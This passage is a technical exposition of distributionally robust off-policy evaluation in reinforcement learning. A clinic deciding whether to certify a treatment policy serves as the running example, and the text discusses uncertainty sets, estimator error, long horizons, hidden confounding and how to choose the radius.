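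If the last three terms shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the estimator is asymptotically normal and, like the localised one-step estimator, semiparametrically efficient. The analyst can then compute a Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. For a one-sided 95% upper bound on the worst-case cost, the analyst adds 1.64 standard errors to the estimate. Suppose the estimate from 20,000 transitions is 8.0% and the terms in the average have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is $0.8/\sqrt{20{,}000}\approx 0.0057$, or 0.57 percentage points, and the upper bound is 8.9%. This bound accounts for both changes in the environment up to $\Lambda$ and sampling error in the log. If the clinic's limit applies to the discounted total instead of the average per step, the analyst divides the bound by $1-\gamma$.

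The theorem assumes independent transitions. Successive days of one patient's treatment are not independent, so a standard error calculated as if they were will usually be too small. The clinic could keep only a few well-separated days per patient, or calculate the standard error by treating each patient, rather than each day, as one observation.

### When the inputs are wrong

Some errors in the inputs leave the bound valid but looser. If $\hat Q$ is correct, then in a large log the estimator gives an upper bound on the worst-case cost for any nonnegative $\hat\omega$ and any thresholds. A wrong threshold can only raise the average pseudo-outcome, just as a poorly chosen $a$ can only raise the KL dual. The bound also holds if the only error in $\hat Q$ comes from using wrong thresholds. $\hat Q$ then solves the Bellman equation with those thresholds, which makes it too high, and the correction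 term averages zero for any $\hat\omega$.

Neither result covers the error a clinic should worry about most. Suppose the log contains very few patients with two complications, so the regression extrapolates from milder cases and $\hat Q$ is too low for these patients. If $\hat\omega$ is also too small for them, the correction term misses most of the shortfall, and the "upper bound" can lie below the true worst case. The Wald interval does not reflect this error because it measures only the scatter of the terms, not the bias that the inputs share.

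### A test with a known answer

For most environments, nobody can calculate the true worst case, even with a perfect simulator, so Bennett and colleagues built one where they could. The state is a number between 0 and 5, and the reward is highest at 0. One action lets the state drift, mostly upward, while the other pushes it down on average but slightly reduces the reward. Lower states are always better, so the worst transitions are easy to write down, and simulating them gives the true worst-case value. The target policy pushes down whenever the state is 2 or higher. The logging policy uses a cutoff of 1.5 and deviates from that rule 5% of the time.

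In each of ten replications, the researchers drew 20,000 transitions, fitted neural networks for the three inputs on half of them, and computed the estimates on the other half. The table gives the mean squared errors for a value between 0 and 1.

| $\Lambda$ | Fitted Q only | Visitation ratio only | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000240 | 0.002722 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.004053 | 0.003584 | 0.003244 |
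| 4 | 0.009799 | 0.013862 | 0.008721 |
| 8 | 0.006247 | 0.052643 | 0.005713 |

The orthogonal estimator has the lowest error in every row, but its lead is large only at $\Lambda=1$, where there is no shift to guard against. From $\Lambda=2$ on, its advantage over fitted Q alone is smaller than the reported standard deviation of the fitted Q errors. Its typical error rises from 0.2 percentage points at $\Lambda=1$ to 5.7 at $\Lambda=2$ and 9.3 at $\Lambda=4$. Estimates with errors that large would be useless for checking a 10% limit unless they reliably overestimated the cost.

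Bennett and colleagues report that all three estimators gave valid bounds at every $\Lambda$, which for rewards means estimates that are too low. The estimators tend to err low by design, and more so when the fitting goes badly, so the researchers ran the fitting five times per replication and kept the 80th percentile of the five values. This step moves the estimate in the risky direction, so it is unsuitable for a clinic that wants a cautious certificate. The published results cover only the accuracy of the estimates, not how often the Wald bound holds.

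### The sepsis simulator

The second experiment uses a larger sepsis simulator than the one Singh and colleagues used, with 46 measurements per patient and 24 possible treatments. Its dynamics come from a machine-learning model fitted to MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The reward is 0 when a patient dies, 1 when a patient recovers and 0.5 for each step before either outcome. After a death or recovery, a new patient replaces the old one. Bennett and colleagues generated 20,000 consecutive transitions with a well-trained policy. They gave the target policy a tenth as much training, to imitate a risky new candidate.

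At $\Lambda=1$, the orthogonal estimate was 0.532, which matches the true value of $0.532 \pm 0.002$ estimated from long simulations. Fitted Q alone gave 0.546, and the visitation ratio alone gave 0.386. The orthogonal estimates were 0.515 at $\Lambda=2$ and 0.338 at $\Lambda=4$. There is no ground truth for these two, so the experiment does not measure their accuracy.

These numbers warrant caution because they are medians of five runs on the same log, taken after the researchers discarded values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. At $\Lambda=4$, randomness in the fitting still made the runs vary by about 0.09 in either direction. At $\Lambda=2$, fitted Q alone gave 0.454, well below the orthogonal estimate. The visitation ratio alone gave 0.534, which is higher than its estimate at $\Lambda=1$, even though a true worst case cannot improve as the set grows.

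Bennett and colleagues conclude that the policy is not very sensitive to changes up to $\Lambda=2$, but the reward scale makes the drop in value look smaller than it is. Since most steps earn 0.5, the value is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of steps that end in recovery and the share that end in death. A fall from 0.532 to 0.515 cuts that difference from 6.4 to 3.0 percentage points. At a value of 0.338, the share ending in death would exceed the share ending in recovery by 32 percentage points, so at least about a third of all steps would end in death. They say it is unclear whether changes that large are realistic.

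### Hidden factors instead of a new environment

Bruns-Smith and Zhou's set instead allows for hidden confounding in the log. Their $\Lambda$ limits how much unrecorded information can change the odds of the logged action. If the old rule gave a dose with probability $p$ in some state, the true probability of each next state is between $p+(1-p)/\Lambda$ and $p+(1-p)\Lambda$ times its logged probability. With $\Lambda=2$, this multiplier ranges from 0.9 to 1.2 for a dose the doctors chose 80% of the time, and from 0.6 to 1.8 for one they chose 20% of the time. The set is narrow for common doses because hidden information could have had little influence on the choice.

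A certificate over this set corrects for the log's bias but assumes that the environment stays the same. A clinic that is concerned about both bias and a changed environment can use the ratio bound of Bennett and colleagues and multiply the two factors. If hidden information could distort transitions by a factor of up to 1.8 and the new branch could change them by a factor of up to 1.5, $\Lambda=2.7$ covers both. Both methods require hidden factors to arise anew at each step, because a persistent one can bias the estimate far more.

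For more than two actions, Bruns-Smith and Zhou's bound is valid but can be loose, because their uncertainty set limits each dose separately and doesn't require the probabilities of all the doses in a state to add up to 1. Bennett and colleagues limit the transitions directly, so their bound is the tightest possible for any number of actions. Bruns-Smith and Zhou also estimate the whole $Q$ function, which they need for finding better policies, but they have no correction term for the value of one policy, so any error in $\hat Q$ carries directly into the estimate of that value.

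### Total variation with a known worst state

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, developed a fitted method for total variation sets. It searches for the best policy, but for evaluation the analyst only has to replace the best next action with the target policy's. For costs, the pseudo-outcome becomes

$$\hat y=c+\gamma\Big[r\,V_{\max}+(1-r)\,\hat b(s,a)+\big(\hat V(s')-\hat b(s,a)\big)_+\Big],$$

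where $r$ is the radius and $V_{\max}$ the cost from the worst possible state onward. Solving for the best $b$ separately in every state would be hopeless with continuous measurements, so Panaganti and colleagues fit one function $\hat b(s,a)$ that minimises the average of the bracket over the log. In the three-outcome example with $r=0.05$, the fitted threshold would be 0 and the average 9.4%, the same as by hand.

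Finding $V_{\max}$ would normally require a search over all states. Panaganti and colleagues avoid this by assuming a "fail state" that the system cannot leave in any environment in the set, such as a robot's having fallen with no way to get up, or a patient's death. The assumption also reduces the coverage the log needs, because the worst environment adds probability only to the fail state, whose cost the analyst already knows. No other state becomes more common than in the nominal environment, so the log has to cover only the states that policies visit there. The drawback is that the set includes environments in which any patient may die at any step with probability $r$.

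Their guarantee is useful for its shape, not as a margin. The sampling term in the gap between the learned policy and the best one is

$$\frac{16}{r(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\log(2|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\alpha)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions, $C$ the coverage constant, $\alpha$ sets the confidence level, and $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\mathcal G|$ count the candidate functions for $Q$ and $b$. For $r=0.1$, $\gamma=0.9$, perfect coverage and a logarithm of 10, it takes about 4.6 trillion transitions to bring this term below 1, on a scale that ends at 10. The term also explodes as $r$ approaches zero, where the problem becomes ordinary evaluation, so that part must come from the proof technique. In tests on two simulated control tasks, a balancing pole and a hopping robot, the learned policies lost less reward than non-robust ones when the researchers changed the forces, the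 actuator noise or the stiffness of the joints. Those tests did not check whether the estimated worst-case values were accurate.

### Methods that need more than a log

Two papers from November 2026 extend the theory to other uncertainty sets but assume better access to the nominal environment. In *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) cover Wasserstein, total variation, KL and chi-square sets with continuous states and actions. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) study how many samples a KL set requires.

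| Work | Uncertainty set | Task | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues | Ratio bound on transitions | Evaluate one policy | Logged transitions |
| Bruns-Smith and Zhou | Odds-ratio bound on logged actions | Evaluate or learn | Logged runs with unrecorded factors |
| Panaganti and colleagues | Total variation | Learn | Logged transitions |
| Huang and colleagues | Wasserstein, total variation, KL, chi-square | Learn | A log, plus new runs of each successive policy |
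| Wang and colleagues | KL | Learn | Equally many draws for every state and action |

Huang and colleagues first fit a diffusion model to the log and use it to generate as many next states as needed for any state and action. A KL set needs these samples because the KL dual gives no protection when it is computed from a single logged next state. In that case, the expression $a\log e^{V(s')/a}+a\delta$ equals $V(s')+a\delta$, and its minimum over $a$ is $V(s')$. The ratio bound doesn't have this problem because, once the threshold is fixed, its worst case is an ordinary average that regression can estimate from one next state per case. Errors in the diffusion model remain as a bias, which Huang and colleagues keep separate from the radius because they do not intend the radius to cover estimation error.

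Their method also collects new transitions in the nominal environment under each policy it tries. A robotics team with a simulator can do that, but a clinic cannot, because it would have to give patients the new doses before the policy was certified.

Wang and colleagues assume a finite number of states and a "generative model", meaning that the analyst can request any number of next states for every state and action. Let $p$ be the smallest positive transition probability and $\varepsilon$ the accuracy wanted. For a KL radius $\delta$ below 1, they prove that the number of draws needed for each state and action is at most of order

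$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+\min\Big\{e^{\delta/p},\frac{\sqrt\delta}{p},\frac1p\Big\}+\frac{\sqrt\delta}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

ignoring logarithms. The factor in front is the requirement for ordinary reinforcement learning, so the bracket is the price of robustness. With $\gamma=0.9$, $p=0.02$ and $\delta=0.2$, it is about 28. The best earlier bound implied a factor of 500. The price depends on $p$ because a KL set can make a rare outcome much more common, and the analyst must have seen that outcome often enough to know its nominal probability.

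Once $\delta$ reaches $\log(1/p)$, which is 3.9 here, the set includes transition probabilities that send every patient to the worst next state that has nonzero probability. The bound is then easy to estimate because it depends only on which next states are possible and no longer on how likely they are. About $1/p=50$ draws per state and action are enough to find those states, up to logarithmic factors.

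For total variation, robustness can even reduce the number of samples needed. According to the rates that Wang and colleagues collect from earlier work, a radius of 0.2 at $\gamma=0.9$ halves it compared with ordinary learning. One reason is that a fixed share of patients goes to the worst state regardless of the data, which leaves less to estimate.

These counts are for learning a near-optimal policy, and evaluating a single policy may take fewer. A log also never contains equal numbers of every state and action. If one dose for one kind of patient makes up 0.1% of the records, the clinic needs about 1,000 logged transitions for each required draw of that pair. The states that most affect the worst case are often among the rarest in the log.

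## How quickly the bound loses content as steps and radius grow

More data reduces the sampling error in a worst-case estimate, but the worst case may still be too high to certify the limit. Changes that look negligible on any one day can add up over a long treatment. How fast they add up depends on the type of uncertainty set, how the analyst spreads the radius over the steps, and whether patients can recover from a bad day.

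### A limit on the gap

Let $V_0$ be the policy's nominal value, meaning its expected discounted cost from each state in the nominal environment. Suppose every next-state distribution in a new environment $P$ is within total variation $\rho$ of the nominal one. We can move from one environment to the other one step at a time, letting the patient live under $P$ for $t$ steps and under $P_0$ afterwards. Extending the time under $P$ by one step moves at most a share $\rho$ of the probability, at worst from the cheapest next state to the costliest. This raises the expected future cost by at most $\rho$ times the range of $V_0$. Adding up the discounted increases gives

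$$V_P(s)-V_0(s)\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\rho}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\max V_0-\min V_0\big).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.01$, the right-hand side is 99% of the range. If $V_0$ takes values from zero to the highest possible total, the bound is nearly vacuous, even though only 1% of the probability can move at each step.

This is an upper limit on the gap, and the exact worst case can be much smaller. Reinforcement learning researchers call results of this kind simulation lemmas. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the usual version is loose. It lets another $\rho$ of the probability go wrong at every step, which soon adds up to more than all of it. They instead track the overlap between the two environments' state distributions, which is still at least $(1-\rho)^t$ after $t$ steps. If the costs themselves do not change, their limit on the gap,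 as a share of the highest possible total, is

$$\frac{\gamma\rho}{1-\gamma+\gamma\rho}.$$

| $\rho$ at $\gamma=0.99$ | Usual limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 990% | 91% |

No formula that uses only $\rho$ and $\gamma$ can improve on theirs, because they give an example that reaches it. Stated in costs, the example is a patient who stays in a harmless state forever in the nominal environment but, in the new one, falls with probability $\rho$ per step into a state that incurs the maximum cost from then on. Most environments are less fragile than this, so the formula is useful as a quick check on a radius, but the certificate should come from the robust Bellman equation.

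The same problem occurs in models with more structure. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) studies transitions described by a vector of parameters. It bounds the gap in value between two environments by the distance between their parameter vectors, times a factor polynomial in the number of steps and features. It also constructs cases where the gap grows linearly with that distance.

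A loose bound can be easy to estimate. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) prove that, under total variation, the required sample size starts to fall once $\rho$ exceeds about $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$, it falls roughly tenfold, but the gap can reach 91% of the highest possible total. A narrow confidence interval around a worst-case cost therefore doesn't show that the bound is informative.

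### One hundred steps with a small risk

Suppose a treatment lasts 100 steps, and at each step a patient who is still well has a 0.001 probability of harm. Harm is permanent and costs 1, with no discounting. The nominal harm rate is $1-0.999^{100}=9.5\%$, just within the clinic's 10% limit. For each set, the worst environment has the highest allowed risk at every step. The last column repeats the calculation for a treatment that is a hundred times safer.

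| Set at each step | Highest risk per step | Harm over 100 steps | Harm if the nominal risk is 0.00001 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.10% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Ratio bound, $\Lambda=2$ | 0.20% | 18% | 0.2% |
| Ratio bound, $\Lambda=4$ | 0.40% | 33% | 0.4% |
| Ratio bound, $\Lambda=8$ | 0.80% | 55% | 0.8% |
| KL, $\delta=0.01$ | 0.82% | 56% | 20% |
| Total variation, $\rho=0.01$ | 1.10% | 67% | 63% |

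Total variation gives loose bounds for rare events because it adds one percentage point to the risk at each step, whether the nominal risk is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. Making the treatment a hundred times safer therefore lowers the bound only from 67% to 63%. The bound is useful for a rare, permanent harm only if the radius is much smaller than one divided by the number of steps. KL is less extreme, but it also lets a very rare event become hundreds of times more common.

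The ratio bound multiplies the risk, so a very safe treatment keeps a low bound. But the bound can loosen quickly when harm takes several unlikely steps. If harm requires a patient to deteriorate three times in a row, and each deterioration can become twice as likely ($\Lambda=2$), the harm rate can rise eightfold.

### A radius per step or for the whole treatment

An analyst can also put a single set around the distribution of whole treatment courses. For KL divergence, the chain rule connects the two choices:

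$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)_{\text{course}}=\mathbb E_P\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

A limit of 0.01 per step allows a total of at most 1 over 100 steps. If the analyst instead puts a ball of radius 1 around the whole course, each course counts as a single case and the one-step formula applies. With a nominal harm rate of 9.5%, the worst-case rate is then about 68%, compared with 56% for the per-step set.

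The per-step bound is lower because part of its allowance goes unused. Changing the environment can't raise the risk for a patient who has already been harmed, so the worst per-step environment reaches a total divergence of only 0.69. A whole-course ball of radius 0.69 also gives a bound of about 56%. The same radius of 0.01 therefore gives very different bounds, 56% when applied to each step and only 14% when applied to the whole course.

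A whole-course ball of radius 1 includes environments in which 22% of patients come to harm on the first day, while the per-step set never allows more than 0.82% on any day. The whole-course set is therefore appropriate if the clinic fears a brief disaster, and the per-step set if it expects a slight deterioration throughout. The whole-course set does not require the recorded state to capture everything relevant about a patient's past, but estimating its bound by importance weighting brings back the long products of policy ratios.

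### The effect of the radius alone

A bound can also lose most of its content when there is only one step. Blanchet and colleagues simulated a bandit with five features and three actions, and trained a robust policy on 2,500 cases at a KL radius of 0.2. They used 2,500 new cases to estimate the policy's worst-case reward at several other radii, and averaged the estimates over 1,000 repetitions. For each shift size, they also generated 100 randomly shifted test sets and recorded the lowest average reward among them.

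| KL radius in the test | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reward | 0.2164 | 0.1805 | 0.1574 | 0.1170 | 0.0882 | 0.0646 |
| Lowest reward in 100 random shifts | 0.2613 | 0.2563 | 0.2532 | 0.2461 | 0.2397 | 0.2329 |

The worst-case reward falls by 70% from the smallest radius to the largest. It falls fastest at small radii, roughly as the square-root approximation predicts. Training for robustness made little difference compared with changing the radius. A non-robust linear policy scored 0.2141 at the smallest radius and 0.0601 at the largest.

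The random shifts reduced rewards far less than the worst case did, even at a radius of 0.40. The worst case concentrates on the cases with the lowest rewards, and random changes rarely do. This suggests that a bound at a large radius may be far from what the clinic will experience. It doesn't justify using the milder numbers in a certificate, though, because real changes are not random draws from a KL ball.

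### Hidden factors that persist

So far we have assumed that the log correctly describes the nominal environment. Hidden confounding makes that description wrong, which adds to any error from a change in environment at deployment. The added error can be especially large when the same hidden factor stays with a patient throughout.

Namkoong and colleagues show this with a toy example, restated here for the clinic. Half the patients are frail, but nobody records it. Every frail patient comes to harm and no other patient does, whatever the treatment. Each day, doctors give a drug to 41% of frail patients and 59% of the others, so frailty halves the odds of treatment ($\Gamma=2$). The clinic wants to evaluate a rule that gives the drug every day.

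The drug has no effect, so the rule's true harm rate is 50%. After one day of treatment, the harm rate among treated patients is 41%. After ten days, patients who received the drug every day are 32 times as likely to be robust as frail, and normalised importance weighting estimates a harm rate of 3%. These odds are off by a factor of $\Gamma^{T/2}$ after $T$ decisions, no matter how large the log is. A bound that allows for this distortion at every decision soon becomes vacuous.

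Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, explains why it matters whether hidden factors persist. If they arise afresh at each step, the recorded states still form an MDP, and the robust Bellman equation can bound the policy's value. But a persistent factor can make the next state depend on the patient's whole history, because past treatments carry information about the factor.

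Bruns-Smith compared bounds for the two situations in four small simulated environments, with only the first decision confounded so that the bounds were comparable. The results for two of the environments, expressed as costs, were as follows.

| Environment | Steps | Nominal cost | Bound with fresh factors | Bound that allows persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 8 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 2.39 |
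| Mountain car | 20 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 64.5 |

Part of the difference arises because the bound that allows persistence comes from Namkoong and colleagues, who define $\Gamma$ differently. With identical values of $\Gamma$, their bounds were still unusable in these two environments. Bruns-Smith considers factors that are redrawn at each step plausible for oil-price shocks in monetary policy, but not for a patient's socioeconomic status or an undocumented chronic illness. Even with redrawn factors, the gap between the bound and the nominal value widened as the horizon grew to 200 steps. The bounds are provably tight at long horizons, so the worst case itself moves further from the nominal value.

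Medical knowledge about when hidden factors influence decisions can help tighten the bound. Namkoong and colleagues assume that in sepsis care, hidden factors affect only the first decision about antibiotics, after which staff follow protocols based on recorded measurements. In their simulation, their bounds could show that early antibiotics were better up to $\Gamma=5.6$, compared with 1.75 for a simpler bound. The guarantee fails if doctors keep relying on unrecorded impressions after the first decision.

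The other kind concerns how strongly a hidden factor can affect the patient's next state. In Bruns-Smith's gridworld, limiting this effect to a factor of 2 in the odds guaranteed that the new policy beat the logging policy for every $\Gamma$ tested, up to 10. Without the limit, the guarantee failed before $\Gamma$ reached 3. Someone who understands the mechanism has to supply this limit, because it can't be learned from the log.

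### Patients who recover

Even when the log is sound, a long horizon can loosen the bound, but much less so if the effects of a bad day fade quickly. The limit on the gap depends on the range of $V_0$, which is small when a patient's current state says little about their future costs. Suppose that in the nominal environment every patient, in whatever state, has at least a probability $\beta$ of returning to the same normal condition at the next step. Two patients in different states then differ by at most $c_{\max}$ in today's cost, and their expected future costs differ only in the remaining share $1-\beta$ of cases. The range of $V_0$ is therefore at most $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma+\gamma\beta)$, and the gap, as a share of the highest possible total, is at most

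$$\frac{\gamma\rho}{1-\gamma+\gamma\beta}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\rho=0.01$ and $\beta=0.2$, this is 4.8% instead of 99%. For example, patients who start well and have no nominal risk of falling ill can spend up to 37 of 100 days ill on average if the shift can make 1% of those still well fall ill each day and they never recover. If everyone who falls ill normally recovers the next day, and the shift can keep only 1% of them ill for longer, the maximum average is about one day.

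The assumption has to hold for every state the patient could reach, so it fails for death and permanent injury. It may be reasonable for temporary side effects or missed appointments. The analyst also needs evidence about recovery from states that rarely appear in the log, because one state with slow recovery can make the range of $V_0$ large.

### Shifts in only some states or on some days

An uncertainty set can exclude changes in most states, just as a covariate-only set excludes changes in outcomes. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a simulation lemma that bounds the gap by weighting the change at each state-action pair by how often the policy visits that pair. The visit frequencies can come from either environment, so the analyst can use the nominal one. If the states that may change take up 10% of the policy's discounted time, the bound is a tenth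 of what it would be if every state could change.

In the 100-step example, suppose only the ten days after surgery can change. With a total variation radius of 0.01 on those days, the worst-case harm rate is $1-0.989^{10}\times0.999^{90}=18\%$, compared with 67% when every day can change. This holds only if the clinic is right that the other 90 days will not change. If the daily risk on those 90 days doubles, the rate can reach 25%.

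The timing of the ten changed days doesn't matter for permanent harm that costs 1 whenever it occurs. When costs accumulate, later changes add less cost because less time remains. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) derives how much the bound shrinks in discounted problems when all the uncertain transitions are near the end. With 100 steps, $\gamma=0.99$ and changes only in the last ten steps, its formula reduces the bound to about 6% of its original size. The result assumes that the policy cannot reach those late states any earlier.

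The clinic doesn't have to know in advance which days will change. If it believes that staff shortages can affect at most ten days of any patient's treatment, it can expand the state to include how many more shortage days are possible. The robust Bellman equation still works, and the worst-case harm rate is again 18%. This certificate fails if shortages affect more than ten days of a patient's treatment.

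### Links between transitions

Coupled sets can also rule out changes that could not occur together, as with the nurses who could not neglect both jobs. But the links that help most are usually hard to compute with. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that whenever dynamic programming works on a coupled set, some rectangular set gives the same assessment of a policy, so the analyst needs another method to benefit from links that no rectangular set can reproduce. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the contraction that repeated backups rely on is then missing. Even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, as the Hamiltonian cycle argument showed.

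A tighter bound from an uncertainty set built from shared factors is easy to misread. In simulations, *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) found that such a set gave a less pessimistic worst case than a state-only rectangular set with the same uncertainty budget. But the similarly titled lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that when rewards do not depend on the next state, removing the links between states from a factor set leaves its Bellman operator unchanged. In that case, the improvement must come from allowing a narrower range of transitions within each state rather than from the links. An analyst who uses a factor set therefore needs evidence that the factors describe every possible change.

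### Shorter certified periods

The clinic could certify the rule for ten steps at a time. In the example, the worst-case harm rate over ten steps is 7.7% for $\Lambda=8$ and 10.5% for total variation with $\rho=0.01$, compared with 55% and 67% over 100 steps. The ten-step rates are lower partly because each counts harm over only ten steps. If the 10% limit applies to the whole treatment, each ten-step block can contribute only about 1%, and the nominal rate over ten steps is already 1.0%. Lowering the discount factor similarly tightens the bound by giving less weight to later harm.

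Short periods help when the clinic collects new data between them and uses it to move the centre of the uncertainty set to the current environment. The radius then has to cover only the changes expected before the next review. For this to work, outcomes must appear quickly and the clinic must have a safe way to stop or replace the rule. Any harm that a dose causes after the period ends must also count towards that period's cost, or a drug with delayed side effects could pass every review. Each certificate also needs a higher confidence level, because ten certificates that each have a 5% chance of error could have up to a 50% chance of at least one error. The clinic would have to issue each at 99.5% confidence to keep the overall chance to at most 5%.

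## Choosing the size of the uncertainty set

The clinic's rule passes at a KL radius of 0.01, where the 95% upper bound is 9.4%, and fails at 0.2, where the worst case is 24%. The choice of radius can matter more than the choice of estimator.

### Sampling error and a changed environment

A radius can cover sampling error, a change in the environment, or both. Covering sampling error alone requires only a small KL radius, about $z^2/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $z=1.64$ for a one-sided 95% bound. In the small-radius approximation, this adds $z\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_0(C)/n}$ to the average cost, which is the usual margin of 1.64 standard errors. With 2,000 matching cases, the radius is 0.0007 and the clinic's bound is 5.8%.

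In *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gao and Zha choose their radii to prevent overfitting. According to Blanchet and colleagues, much of the wider literature on distributionally robust optimisation uses uncertainty sets for the same purpose. The radii in those papers therefore don't indicate how much next year's patients will differ from last year's. With two million matching cases, the statistical radius would be below one millionth, however different a new branch is.

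*Welfare at Risk* (2025) recommends a radius close to the expected population shift, plus a margin for estimation error that depends on the sample size. Its simulations use a target population at a chi-square distance of 0.080 and samples of 40, 150 and 600 cases. A radius chosen this way gave a welfare guarantee that the non-robust bound did not.

For KL sets, the margin added to the shift radius has to be larger than the statistical radius, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the clinic wants to cover a shift of 0.01 and the statistical radius is 0.0007. Adding the two gives a radius of 0.0107 around the estimated harm rate of 5%, and a bound of 8.5%, which is too low. The analyst should instead first bound the nominal harm rate at 5.8%, then apply the shift of 0.01 to that bound, which gives 9.4%. Reaching 9.4% with a single radius around the estimate would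 take a margin of about 0.006, nine times the statistical radius. Total variation and Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so the analyst can safely add their radii.

Hidden confounding is a separate problem. Mandal points out that it centres the set on an environment that never existed, and the worst case is then taken over changes from that environment. Mandal suggests combining the set with a limit on the confounding but leaves this to future work.

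### The Michigan voting study

An analyst with records from several environments can measure how much those environments differed. Blanchet and colleagues did this with data from a trial that sent letters to voters before Michigan's August 2006 primary election. The data cover 180,002 voters from different households in 101 cities. The trial randomly assigned five ninths of them to get no letter and one ninth to get each of four letters. The mildest letter appealed to civic duty, and the strongest showed the household's voting record alongside its neighbours' records.

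The reward was 1 for voting and 0 otherwise, minus a cost that ranged from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for the strongest letter. The researchers set these costs close to the average turnout under each action so that no action would be the obvious choice for everyone.

They held out each city in turn and learned policies, in the form of small decision trees, from the other 100. To choose a radius, they compared groups of training cities with each other:

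1. Pick 20% of the training cities at random and compare them with the other 80%.
2. Sort birth years into five groups and household sizes into four. Without this step, a birth year that occurs in only one pool could make the KL divergence infinite.
3. Compute the divergence for demographic characteristics and for past voting separately, and add the two.
4. Fit a logistic regression of turnout in each pool, and add the average divergence between their predictions.

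Over 100 random splits, about 90% of the estimated shifts were below 0.2. The table shows how the policies' average rewards varied across the 101 held-out cities.

| Policy | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust | 0.099 | −0.110 | −0.069 | −0.036 |
| Robust, $\delta=0.1$ | 0.099 | −0.101 | −0.049 | −0.022 |
| Robust, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.090 | −0.079 | −0.052 | −0.022 |
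| Robust, $\delta=0.3$ | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.041 | −0.019 |
| Robust, $\delta=0.4$ | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.043 | −0.020 |

The robust policies did better in the bad cities, and their mean rewards were comparable to the non-robust policy's 0.039. At $\delta=0.4$, however, the paper's example tree sends letters only to people born in 1917 or earlier and to very large households. Sending nothing has the least variable reward, so a large enough radius makes it the best choice for nearly every voter.

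Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers measured rewards. An average city has about 1,800 voters, and more than half of them got no letter. All of those voters' records can be used to score a policy that sends nothing, but only a ninth of the city's voters can be used to score a policy that sends everyone the strongest letter. The standard error of the city's score is about 0.015 for the first policy and 0.034 for the second. Scores for a policy that mostly sends nothing would therefore vary less between cities even if all cities were identical.

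The comparison also concerns the rewards of learned policies, but certification requires knowing how often a policy's reward in the held-out city was at least as high as its worst-case bound.

### From past differences to the next environment

The estimate of 0.2 is probably too low for a single new city. Grouping birth years can only reduce a KL divergence, because it hides differences within each group. Pooling cities reduces it too. For example, suppose 10% of an old clinic's cases are unusual, and two equally large branches have 4% and 16%. The branches' divergences from the old clinic's case mix are 0.025 and 0.017, but their pooled divergence is zero because their pooled share is also 10%. Blanchet and colleagues compared pools of about 20 and 80 cities, but then tested each policy in one city.

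Small samples have the opposite effect, because samples differ even when they come from identical populations. If the populations are identical, with $k$ kinds of patients, $n$ records from the new population and a very large log, the estimated divergence averages about $(k-1)/(2n)$. For 40 kinds of patients and 200 records, that is 0.10. This bias was negligible in Michigan, where the 20 cities average about 36,000 voters each, but it could account for most of a clinic's estimate. The clinic can check by drawing random samples of 200 records from its own log and measuring each sample's divergence from the rest of the log.

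A good estimate of past shifts helps only if the next environment resembles the past ones. Suppose the clinic has measured the shifts of $K$ earlier branches, and the new branch is no more likely than any of them to have the largest shift. Then the new shift is no larger than the largest earlier one with probability at least $K/(K+1)$. The clinic needs 19 earlier branches for a 95% guarantee, and four give only 80%, however many patients each branch has. Repeated splitting does not raise this guarantee, since all 100 splits in Michigan reused the same cities.

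The new branch might also be unusual for a reason the clinic already knows, such as being the first in a rural area. The Michigan cities all voted in the same election, so the differences between them do not show how much a city changes from one election to the next. Evidence from other fields is also thin. Mandal's experiments are semi-synthetic because the original welfare records cannot be freely redistributed, and he calls validation on real data from several sites an important next step.

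An analyst with data from only one environment can try to simulate a shift by holding out part of the data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that many robust methods set the radius by heuristics or even arbitrarily, because the size of the shift is generally unknown. It orders the training examples in each group along a line so that similar ones are close together, holds out the top and bottom fifths in turn, and picks the radius that gives the best accuracy for minority groups. This is a sensible way to tune a classifier, but the held-out fifths of last year's patients may be very different from the patients at a new branch.

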